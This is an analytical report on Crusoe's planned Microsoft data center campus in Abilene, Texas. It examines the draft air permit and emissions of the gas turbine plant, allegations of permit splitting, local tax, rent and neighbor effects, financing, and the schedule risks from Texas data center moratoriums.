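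The diesel generators can emit roughly a hundred times as much nitrogen oxides as the new gas turbines for the same amount of power, so regular testing of a large set of backup generators matters to people living nearby. According to TCEQ's draft operating permit, the federal limit for the 62 diesel generators on the first campus is 6.4 grams of nitrogen oxides and unburned hydrocarbons combined per kilowatt-hour. The new turbines would average about 0.06 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilowatt-hour if they ran all year at full power.

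How much pollution the neighbors breathe will depend on the height of the stacks, the wind and how many turbines run at once, as well as the total tons emitted. The air-quality review for a major permit is supposed to estimate that amount.

### The draft permit of November 2026

TCEQ had drafted a permit but not issued it by early December 2026. On November 20, shortly after Texas ended a pause on data center permits that began in September, the agency announced a December 21 public meeting in Abilene, according to Deceleration's *Abilene Longhorn Data Center Public Hearing Called for Dec. 21* (2026).

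The draft permit would allow 1,330 MW of new generating capacity, down from the 1,398 MW Crusoe requested. These figures exactly match the output of 39 and 41 turbines, respectively. The plant could emit nearly 6.8 million tons of greenhouse gases a year. Inside Climate News' *Data Center Developers in Texas Plan Massive New Gas Power Projects* earlier gave 8 million tons for the Abilene application, though that figure may include the 1.6 million tons from the first plant.

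Other pollutants fell much more. Deceleration reports a total of just over 1,600 tons a year of criteria pollutants. Crusoe's first proposal listed about 3,100 tons with volatile organic compounds, or 2,300 tons without them (they are not strictly criteria pollutants, but many counts include them). Either way, the total fell by around 30% or more, while the plant's capacity fell by only 5%. Crusoe probably accepted tighter limits during TCEQ's technical review, which would be a benefit of the slower process.

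At the December meeting, residents can question Crusoe and TCEQ and put comments on the record. The meeting is not a contested case hearing, in which opponents can present evidence to an administrative judge, although Deceleration's headline calls it a hearing. Kathryn Guerra and James Doty, both formerly of TCEQ, advise residents near such projects to request a contested case hearing, but Guerra considers approval in Abilene "a foregone conclusion".

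### The connection to Microsoft

Deceleration's account of the draft does not name Microsoft either, so the main evidence for the connection is still the blueprints that Epoch AI cites and the planned 2027 start.

The applicant's identity is also consistent with the new plant serving Microsoft. Crusoe Energy Systems applied for the new turbines itself, while an association for the first campus owns the existing plant, according to Global Energy Monitor. A separate owner makes sense if the new plant serves a separate tenant. Deceleration describes the project as an expansion for data centers on the same site, and Microsoft's two data centers are the only ones Crusoe has announced there beyond the original eight.

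The application is very probably for Microsoft's plant. Its 1,330 MW exceeds the 900 MW in Crusoe's announcement, but that is only weak evidence against this, because the plant needs a margin for hot weather and repairs. Even 39 turbines would produce about 1,130 MW on a hot afternoon, still more than 900 MW. Crusoe may build fewer turbines or share them with the first campus, so powering Microsoft's computers may not produce all the emissions the permit allows.

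### How much carbon dioxide the plant could emit

The draft permit works out at about 5.1 million tons of greenhouse gases a year for each gigawatt, nearly all of it carbon dioxide. At that rate, if the plant produced its full 900 MW in every hour of the year, it would generate about 7.9 million megawatt-hours and emit about 4.6 million tons, which is a simple upper bound on its annual emissions.

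Environmental Integrity Project's *The Power Behind AI* (2026) gives a second emissions rate. The group counted at least 74 gas plants planned for American data centers, with a combined capacity of 143 GW and emissions of nearly 662 million tons a year. At that average rate, a 900 MW plant would emit about 4.2 million tons a year. The average is probably lower than the first rate because many of the other plants would use more efficient combined-cycle turbines.

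The higher estimate is the better upper bound because it is based on the equipment Crusoe wants to install in Abilene. By the Environmental Integrity Project's conversion, 4.6 million tons a year is about as much as a million cars emit. Actual emissions should be lower, because Microsoft's buildings would cause 4.1 to 4.4 million tons even if every computer ran at full power all year, which is unlikely.

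The permit's limit of 6.8 million tons is almost 50% higher than the upper bound because the permit covers 1,330 MW. Crusoe would come close to that legal maximum only by running nearly all the turbines nearly all the time, and Microsoft's two buildings couldn't use that much electricity.

Even 4 million tons is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's climate pledge. In January 2020 the company promised to be carbon negative by 2030, removing more carbon from the air each year than it emits. The plant should open in 2027 and could run for decades.

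Gas power doesn't strictly break the promise, because Microsoft can pay others to remove carbon, such as by planting forests or by capturing and burying carbon dioxide. But the upper bound on emissions is about 4.2 million metric tons a year. Removing all of it at an assumed $100 per metric ton would cost about $420 million a year, as much as the campus's gas would cost at $6 per million Btu. Cheap forestry credits would lower the cost, but they are the least reliable kind of removal.

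Microsoft could report lower emissions from the plant than the turbines produce. If Crusoe owns the turbines and sells the power, Microsoft would normally report the emissions as coming from purchased electricity. Companies often reduce that figure by buying certificates from wind and solar farms, but doing so would not change what the turbines in Abilene emit. The certificates help the climate only to the extent that they lead someone to build clean power that would not otherwise exist.

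### Did Crusoe split the permits to avoid review?

Buckheit, Guerra and Doty all object to how Crusoe got its permits. Under federal rules, regulators are supposed to judge a project as a whole. If a developer intends to build 51 turbines but applies for ten first, those ten can stay under the limits for a minor permit, and the developer can start running them before regulators review the other 41. According to Floodlight, EPA handbooks call minor permits obtained this way "sham permits".

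Buckheit said that "all of this should have been rolled into one permit" and that the staggered approach could violate EPA policy. Guerra and Doty think TCEQ should have required a major permit from the start. Guerra now works for Public Citizen, which campaigns against lax permitting of data centers. Doty, who spent nearly 30 years at TCEQ, doubted that Crusoe had made a "last-minute decision to suddenly expand".

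TCEQ did not answer Floodlight's specific questions. Its representative wrote that the agency "only issues air permits that comply" with state and federal rules, including those on public participation. Crusoe replied that the first ten turbines were only for backup power. That could affect how much they pollute, but Crusoe's reply doesn't address the charge of splitting, especially since the permits allow continuous use.

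The evidence that Crusoe planned the larger plant from the beginning is circumstantial. Floodlight points to promotional material from May 2025 in which the developers said they had contracts for 1.2 GW of power by the end of that year. This is weak evidence, because 1.2 GW is also the size of the first campus's grid connection. Crusoe's order for ten GE turbines in December 2024 is slightly stronger evidence, since it installed only five of that model on the first campus. But Crusoe was also developing other sites, and it began discussing the Abilene expansion with Oracle and OpenAI only in mid-2025.

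Intent may not determine whether the two groups of turbines count as one project. Under EPA policy, the test is whether projects are "substantially related", technically or economically, and projects more than three years apart are presumed separate. Several facts favor treating them as one. Crusoe applied for the second group about a year after the first, TCEQ gives both groups the same site name and identification number, and both were originally meant to power one campus with the same intended tenants.

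On the other hand, the first plant mainly backs up Oracle's buildings, while the second would be the main supply for Microsoft's, and each could work without the other. Crusoe could reasonably argue that it had no firm second project when it applied for the first plant's permit.

Ownership also matters, because adjacent equipment normally counts as one source of pollution only if the same people control it. In June 2025 the first plant passed to the Abilene Data Center Campus Master Association, which stated on the transfer form that it was not an affiliate of the previous owner. But Meszaros' filing gives a Crusoe email address for the association's general counsel and names a Crusoe employee as its representative for the permit. These documents make it hard to argue that Crusoe has no role in running the first plant.

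So the charge is plausible but unproven. Under the minor permits, residents had no chance to comment on ten turbines, the closest of which are about 500 yards from a family's house. The effect on emissions is less clear, since at least five of those turbines have the catalysts that a major permit would probably have required. A full review might still have led to lower limits, as it seems to have done for the new plant.

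Residents may not hear about a project even when it requires a major permit. The company has to publish a notice in a local newspaper within 30 days, and the comment period begins when the notice appears, according to Rose and Guerra (2026), in *Find Track and Challenge TCEQ Permits for Data Centers*. Omaira Garcia, whose ranch is next to the turbines, learned from Floodlight's reporters about the application for 41 more.

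Guerra also doubts that TCEQ can enforce whatever limits it sets. She said the agency had more than 1,400 unresolved enforcement cases and had settled 39 in the past year. TCEQ disputed this, saying that it had carried out more than 100,000 investigations in 2025 and that it took few enforcement actions because most companies comply.

### Taxes and jobs

Nearly everything known about the economic effects in Abilene concerns the first campus. The city gave it an 85% tax abatement, temporarily giving up most of the property tax it would otherwise have collected. Oracle estimated that Abilene would still receive about $30 million a year (Hunt, McAfee and Walden, 2026, *Officials say data centers can boost local economies*). That is about $250 per resident, though the estimate also includes money from the influx of workers.

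City leaders told TIME that property tax alone would bring in millions of dollars a year after the tax breaks. Misty Mayo, the head of the Development Corporation of Abilene, said in a promotional video for Stargate that the revenue was helping revitalize downtown and the public schools. Crusoe told Floodlight its investments were paying for fire trucks, road improvements and school expansions. Texas school districts cannot grant this kind of tax abatement, so schools may gain more from the campus than the city does.

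All these claims come from people with an interest in the project, but they are plausible because data centers are extremely valuable property and need few services. Abilene might have attracted the project with a smaller tax break and collected more, since Crusoe wanted a site with power and cheap land, and Lancium already had one.

It is unclear whether the abatement also covers Microsoft's buildings, which could matter more than any other local term of the deal. Crusoe registered the buildings at about $12.8 billion. If the city taxed that value at a round 0.75%, it would collect $96 million a year without an abatement and $14 million with an 85% abatement. These are only rough estimates, because the assessed value may well be lower than the construction cost, and chips would add to it.

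Oracle's representatives said the first campus had created 9,000 construction jobs and would create 1,000 long-term ones, or about 125 per building. At that rate, Microsoft's two buildings would add 250 long-term jobs. The number may be higher because the buildings are larger and have a power plant, but most of the jobs would still be in construction. Microsoft's campus should therefore help keep builders in Abilene after they finish the first campus.

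The benefit to local businesses is uneven. An employee at a downtown brewery told Hunt and colleagues that many new customers were there for the data center. Employees at a theater, a coffee shop and a delicatessen had noticed no increase. A bookstore owner said downtown had become busier but thought its revival had started long before the data centers.

### Rent and the housing shortage

The most serious local cost so far is higher rent. Average rent in Abilene was almost $2,600 a month in August 2026, nearly 50% more than a year before and higher than in Austin, according to Zillow figures reported by Hunt and colleagues. Zillow's average probably reflects homes on the market, so people who stayed in their old homes may pay much less. But if about 2,900 households had to pay the whole increase of around $870 a month, their extra rent would equal the $30 million a year that Oracle expects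 Abilene to receive.

Abilene was short of housing before 2024. It has three universities and Dyess Air Force Base, where the military plans to expand its operations. The 9,000 construction jobs are a large number for a city of about 120,000 people, and many of the workers came from elsewhere. Landlords can charge them more than local families can pay. One renter told Hunt and colleagues that a previous landlord had refused to renew the lease in order to turn the house into a $7,000-a-month Airbnb.

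The data centers have brought more people to Abilene, but they also seem to have slowed the construction of new homes. Gene Lantrip, an Abilene homebuilder, told The Texas Tribune that his houses took two months longer to build than before the data centers came. Homebuilders have to compete for electricians with large data centers, which need thousands of them.

People with little money have fared worst. Michael Prado, a case manager at the shelter Abilene Hope Haven, said finding someone a home used to take just over a month and could now take up to six. Some families he helps cannot spend more than $1,020 a month on a one-bedroom home, including utilities, and he can't find any at that price. Gene Reed of the housing authority said moving farther out is a problem for some low-income families because they depend on the city's buses (KACU, 2026). Abilene Christian University said in June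 that more than 100 incoming students had nowhere to live and that it would reopen an old dormitory.

Prado was unsure whether the data center was to blame, and no study separates its effect from the other causes. But the timing and the number of workers make it very likely that construction drove up rents. It is less clear how much of the increase is due to Microsoft's campus. Crusoe had started work there by the spring of 2026, so workers on both projects were competing for homes by August, but the first campus had been drawing workers since 2024.

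Microsoft's campus will probably prolong the housing shortage more than worsen it. Crusoe expected to finish the first campus around the end of 2026, and many of its workers could then work next door for another year. Rents may fall when they leave, which would help renters but hurt anyone who had built apartments expecting the boom to continue.

### Neighbors, traffic and water

Garcia, an Air Force veteran with two children, told Floodlight she learned what was being built next to her home only after construction began and clouds of dust reached the house. She also described litter along the fences and traffic that sometimes kept her from leaving her driveway. She put the house up for sale but received no offers. Her neighbor Paul Daniel, 81, who has lived there for 44 years, said the home he meant to leave to his children had lost much of its value.

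Lexi Smith, who lives across the street from the construction, told Hunt and colleagues that it had damaged roads and made the air and water worse. These accounts include no measurements, so they do not establish how much pollution reached anyone's property. They are good evidence about traffic, dust and whether residents received notice, which people can observe for themselves.

Crusoe responded that it takes "quality-of-life concerns seriously" and is committed to being a responsible neighbor. Garcia said nobody from the project had contacted her, even after she appeared in a documentary about it.

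These complaints are about the first campus, but the same roads will carry traffic to Microsoft's buildings. The new turbines could affect the neighbors much more than the first ten, because those are supposed to run only as backup, while dozens of new ones would probably run day and night.

The secrecy of the negotiations has also caused resentment. Molly Cedillo, one of the demonstrators at a panel in September 2026, carried a sign reading "No More Backroom Data Center Deals" (KTTZ, 2026). Others there were worried about water and the cost of living.

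Water use is probably the weakest of the objections. The Abilene project needs 8 million gallons of city water for its first fill, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). The developers say a large office uses about that much in a year. The figure appears to be for the first campus. At a similar rate per megawatt, Microsoft's buildings would need about 6.5 million gallons, roughly what they would lose in a day if they were cooled by evaporation.

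### Microsoft's promises to local communities

In January 2026, two months before the Abilene deal, Microsoft published "Community-First AI Infrastructure", a set of promises to communities near its data centers. It promised to pay enough for its electricity that other customers' bills would not rise, to use little water and replace more than it uses, and to create local jobs. It also promised to add to the local tax base without asking for property tax cuts, to pay for AI training, and to support local nonprofits.

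The Abilene project fits Microsoft's promises about electricity and water fairly well. The on-site power plant spares other customers the cost of new power lines, although its demand for gas could raise prices slightly. The cooling system uses little water, but to keep its water promise Microsoft would also have to replace more than the campus consumes.

Microsoft's promise on property tax is the one most at risk. The company framed its promises around data centers that it builds, owns and operates, but Crusoe builds and owns the buildings in Abilene. A tenant in a lease like this usually pays the property tax, so if Crusoe's tax break covers the new buildings, Microsoft could benefit from an abatement it never asked for. Microsoft could settle the question by stating publicly that it will pay the full tax in Abilene, whatever Crusoe has negotiated.

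None of Microsoft's promises addresses rising rents or air pollution, the complaints that matter most in Abilene.

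## Construction, financing and Crusoe's record since March 2026

Crusoe has started building for Microsoft, but there is little public evidence of its progress. The newest detailed satellite image in Epoch AI's record of the site dates from January 16, 2026, when workers were still clearing land. Crusoe announced the campus ten weeks later. Epoch AI updated the record on July 25 and still listed the campus as under construction, with no computers running.

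On June 9 Crusoe said construction had recently begun, according to a Bloomberg report summarized by ServerNews. Crusoe probably meant foundations or steelwork, because land clearing had started the previous November. It had registered February and March as the start dates for the two shells, so it may have started a month or two late, though "recently" is too vague to measure the delay. Neither Epoch AI's record nor Crusoe's statements show whether either building had walls or a roof by December.

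The power plant is probably less advanced than the buildings. It was still "planned" in September, according to TechSpot's *This startup believes smaller, modular data centers can solve AI's infrastructure bottleneck* (2026), which draws on a Wall Street Journal interview with Crusoe's chief executive, Chase Lochmiller. A company generally needs a major air permit before it starts building the equipment the permit covers, and TCEQ had not issued one by early December. In the meantime, Crusoe could prepare the ground and take delivery of turbines but should not have been installing them.

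TechSpot also reports that the plant will burn gas and supply Microsoft's part of the site, which supports what the permit application implied.

The buildings could well be ready by mid-2027, but the power supply is a bigger worry. Crusoe delivered the first two Abilene buildings in under a year, according to Converge Digest's *Crusoe Plans 900 MW Campus in Abilene to Support Microsoft Workloads*. Microsoft's buildings are larger and hold far more electrical equipment, but Crusoe has allowed itself more time to build them.

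### Who is paying for the campus

Neither Crusoe nor Microsoft appears to have disclosed who is financing the Microsoft campus. For the first campus, Crusoe announced its joint venture four months after breaking ground, and announced funding for the other six buildings two months after starting construction on them. No comparable news had appeared more than eight months after the Microsoft announcement.

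Crusoe may have borrowed privately. Microsoft has one of the strongest credit ratings of any company, so a bank should be willing to lend against the rent Microsoft owes. Crusoe may instead be paying for the early work itself, with a large construction loan to follow.

On October 22, Crusoe and the investment firm Neuberger announced a $700 million financing facility for "the power infrastructure for Crusoe's AI factories", the closest thing to a public clue about how the plant is being funded. The announcement's title, as listed in Crusoe's newsroom, does not name a site. At the cost per megawatt of the first campus's gas plant, $700 million would pay for about half of a 900 MW plant, and Crusoe has other campuses that need generators.

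Crusoe almost certainly needs outside money. It registered the buildings at about $12.8 billion, and the plant might add $1.3 billion. If the owners put up a third of the total, as they did on the first campus, they would need about $4.7 billion, more than the $3.9 billion Crusoe raised from investors in September for the whole company. Crusoe will probably bring in partners again, if it has not already.

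### The first campus as a test of delivery

Crusoe's record of keeping to schedule on the first campus is mixed so far. That record is the best evidence of whether Crusoe will finish the Microsoft buildings on time, since they are next door and many of the same workers could build them.

| Work | Crusoe's original target | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings 1 and 2 | Power in the first half of 2025 | Crusoe met the target, but Epoch AI estimates that Building 2 was not fully operational until late December 2025 |
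| Buildings 3 to 8 | Finished by mid-2026 | Crusoe moved the target to the end of 2026 |
| First Microsoft building | Power in mid-2027 | Construction had recently begun in June 2026 |

*Crusoe Begins Second Phase of Abilene Data Center, Adding Six Buildings* (Raffetto, 2025) gives mid-2026 as the original target for finishing the first campus's six later buildings. Crusoe had not met that target by June 9, 2026, when all six were still under construction, according to ServerNews.

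The revised date looks more achievable. In September Oracle gave investors a capacity figure for six of the eight buildings, presumably because those six were ready or nearly ready. That would leave Crusoe a little over three months to finish the other two. Crusoe could plausibly have power in all eight by the end of December, but the last buildings will probably not be full of working computers until sometime in 2027.

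In March 2025 Crusoe expected the six buildings to take about 15 months, and a year later it expected them to take about 21. It also allowed roughly 15 months between announcing the Microsoft campus and powering the first building there. The same overrun of about six months would delay that building to the end of 2027. This is only one precedent, and Crusoe now has more experience, but the first campus's initial grid connection was already well advanced when Crusoe broke ground, an advantage Microsoft's campus lacks.

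### Google and the Wyoming site

The June pause at Crusoe's campus near Cheyenne, Wyoming, raises the question of whether large customers trust Crusoe to build on time and at an acceptable price. Crusoe had been developing the campus with Tallgrass, an energy company backed by the investment firm Blackstone. Crusoe attributed the pause to an unnamed customer, while Collins reported that Google had pressed for the pause and that Crusoe had failed to win Google's business.

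These accounts are compatible if Google was the intended tenant, asked Crusoe to stop work and never signed a lease. Crusoe's version would then be accurate but flattering to the company.

On November 6 Crusoe announced that Google had bought the site. It called the sale the "completion" of its work there, which consisted of choosing the site, obtaining government approvals and planning the power supply. The plan combined fuel cells, grid power and gas turbines, and carbon capture could be added later. Crusoe did not give the price.

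The purchase shows that Google wanted the site. It also suggests that Google did not want to rent a building there from Crusoe, at least on the terms Crusoe offered. If Google objected to the cost or timing, a tenant's two most likely complaints, that would be a warning for Abilene too. But Google may have preferred to own the campus, as large technology companies often do.

Crusoe is still the developer of Google's campus in Armstrong County, Texas, which is under construction, so Google has not lost confidence in it altogether. The Wyoming project stopped before it could test whether Crusoe can put up a building, so it is better evidence about Crusoe's ability to keep a tenant.

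### More than 6 GW of contracts

Crusoe's contracted capacity grew despite the loss of Wyoming. In June the company said it had 4.9 GW under contract, excluding Wyoming but including the first Abilene campus and capacity for its own cloud service. By September Lochmiller was claiming more than 6 GW. Ten days after Crusoe gave the June figure, Stan reported Meta's deals for about 1.6 GW, which could explain the whole increase if Crusoe had not already counted them.

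Crusoe also describes a "pipeline" of more than 40 GW. According to ServerNews, this includes projects that Crusoe is still discussing with possible tenants, so much of it may never be built. The 4.9 GW under contract is more certain, but it includes capacity that Crusoe has yet to build. In June, only the first two Abilene buildings were operating, with a little over 200 MW, or about 4% of the contracted total.

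Crusoe has to meet all these commitments at around the same time. TechSpot counts two other Crusoe projects in Texas and one in Missouri, besides Abilene and Armstrong County. Crusoe has not named a tenant for its two Jayton buildings, though *Massive 1.5 million sq ft data center campus planned for West Texas* (Udinmwen, 2026) suggests the tenant could be Meta. Crusoe can use the same designs and suppliers at several sites, which should save time. But it also has to divide its managers, electricians and generators among them, so a delay at one site could spread to others.

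Investors still backed Crusoe in September, when Atreides Management, Valor Equity Partners and the Abu Dhabi fund Mubadala led the $3.9 billion funding round. The round valued Crusoe at about $30.9 billion, including the new money, so the round's investors received about an eighth of the company.

The valuation reflects expected growth more than Crusoe's record of finishing on time. Part of the company's appeal to investors was Spark, a new small data center that Crusoe builds in a factory and delivers by truck. Spark is mainly for inference, the running of finished AI models, and Lochmiller said "You don't actually need an Abilene to do that". For Microsoft, the main benefit of the round is that Crusoe is less likely to run out of money if Abilene costs more than planned.

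### The Texas moratorium

Governor Greg Abbott imposed two pauses on data center approvals in 2026. The first, on August 3, covered connections to the ERCOT grid. Abbott ordered ERCOT and its regulator, the Public Utility Commission, to audit every data center seeking a connection before approving any more. According to the Washington Examiner's *Abbott’s data center moratorium stirs mixed reactions in Texas*, ERCOT had requests for 474 GW, more than five times its record peak demand, and about 90% of the new requests came from data centers.

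In response to the order, ERCOT promptly suspended the notices it had planned to send on August 7 as part of "Batch Zero", its first group study of large new customers, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke. KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026) reported that about 300 large data centers could face delays, but that the directive did not cover many other projects.

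A data center with its own power plant could avoid the August order by not asking for a grid connection. On September 21 Abbott mostly closed this loophole by telling TCEQ to issue no permits for data centers until the audits were complete. The Gilmer Mirror's *Gov. Greg Abbott broadens moratorium on data center approvals* (2026), a reprint from The Texas Tribune, says the second order appeared to be aimed at behind-the-meter projects. Microsoft's campus is one of these and was waiting for a TCEQ permit.

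Accounts of the orders mention no exemption for projects under construction. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Texas Governor Orders Data Center Moratorium* (2026) warned that the August order would disrupt projects already under way. But *Abilene's Stargate Project Campus Leads Texas' $89.5 Billion*, from Industrial Info Resources, which follows the industry, predicted little effect on active construction.

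Both can be right, because the orders stopped officials from granting new approvals but did not require builders to stop work. Crusoe could keep working on the first campus, which already had its grid connection and turbines, and on Microsoft's buildings. But it could not get the air permit for the power plant for those buildings.

The pause was not absolute. The campaign group Public Citizen (2026) told state lawmakers in August, before the order to TCEQ, that there was no real moratorium. Baddour (2026) later reported in *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott’s Pause, Report Finds* that Public Citizen and the research group FracTracker had identified 35 permitting actions in the weeks after Abbott ordered a moratorium. A permitting action is not necessarily the final approval of a new plant, so the count does not show how many projects were approved despite the pause.

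*Texas officials resume environmental permits for data centers* (Foxhall, 2026) reported that TCEQ had resumed issuing permits by November 17. The pause therefore lasted about eight weeks and probably delayed Microsoft's project by less than that. TCEQ announced the public meeting on the Abilene permit only three days later, which suggests that its staff had kept working on the draft during the pause.

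A second moratorium would be much more serious. Abbott lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, who has promised to pause data centers from when she takes office in January until lawmakers pass stricter rules, according to Focal News' *Texas Resumes Data Center Permits After Abbott's Pause* (2026). The legislature's regular session runs from January to about the end of May. If TCEQ has not issued the Abilene permit before the pause begins, Crusoe could have to wait until summer 2027, when the first building is supposed to have power.

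Hinojosa has not published an order, so it is unclear whether she would exempt projects with draft permits. A government order might also excuse Crusoe from compensating Microsoft if a building is late. After the August order, Troutman Pepper Locke advised companies to check their contracts for clauses that excuse delays caused by government orders, but the Abilene lease is private.

### What could delay the first building

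The air permit is the most serious risk to the schedule. TCEQ will hold its public meeting on December 21, only a few weeks before Hinojosa takes office, and must answer the public's comments before it can issue the permit. If opponents obtain a contested case hearing, the process could take months longer even without a moratorium.

Even if TCEQ issued the permit in January, Crusoe would have only about five months before mid-2027, and it needed 13 months to clear the land and build the first gas plant. It can save time by preparing the site and installing only part of the new plant at first. One building should draw about 400 to 440 MW at full load. Supplying that on a hot afternoon would take 14 to 16 of Crusoe's proposed turbines, not counting spares.

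Crusoe's target is only to energize the first building, which it could do with a few turbines while Microsoft installs the first racks. Energizing the building by mid-2027 is therefore still possible, but full operation by then is very unlikely.

Turbine supply should be less of a problem than the permit. Crusoe has ordered more GE turbines than it has installed at Abilene, and the surplus would be enough for one building if Crusoe has not promised it to another site. The supply of batteries, transformers and switches is harder to judge because Crusoe has said little about them. A shortage of any one of them could delay the plant even if Crusoe has enough turbines.

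Crusoe does not appear to have named a gas supplier for the new plant. One building at full load would need roughly 90 million cubic feet of gas a day, slightly more than the first campus's plant uses with all its turbines running. A pipeline built only for the first plant could supply most of one building's needs if that plant were idle, but it could not supply both buildings. Unless Crusoe has already arranged more pipeline capacity, it will need to do so by the time Building 10 opens.

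If the new plant is late, the first campus's grid connection and gas plant could together run one Microsoft building, at least for a while. That campus may have up to 210 MW of unused grid capacity, and its gas plant can produce about 360 MW. But Oracle would lose much of its backup power, so Crusoe would probably need Oracle's consent as well as ERCOT's permission to use the grid connection.

A new full-size grid connection is unlikely to arrive in time. Texas's Senate Bill 6, passed in 2025, also requires users of 75 MW or more to disclose information about their projects and makes them subject to cutoffs when the grid is short of power. Microsoft's buildings are far above that threshold.

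A labor shortage could delay the buildings more than the plant. If the first campus is late again, it will compete with the expansion for electricians. Lochmiller is promoting Spark partly as a way to avoid needing large construction crews, which suggests that Crusoe expects the shortage to last.

Chips are the least likely cause of delay. The first building could hold about 1,200 Vera Rubin racks, slightly more than Nvidia now ships in a month, though Nvidia's other customers and Microsoft's other data centers also need racks from that supply. If the chips were late, Crusoe could still energize the building on time, but Microsoft would be paying for a building it could not yet use.
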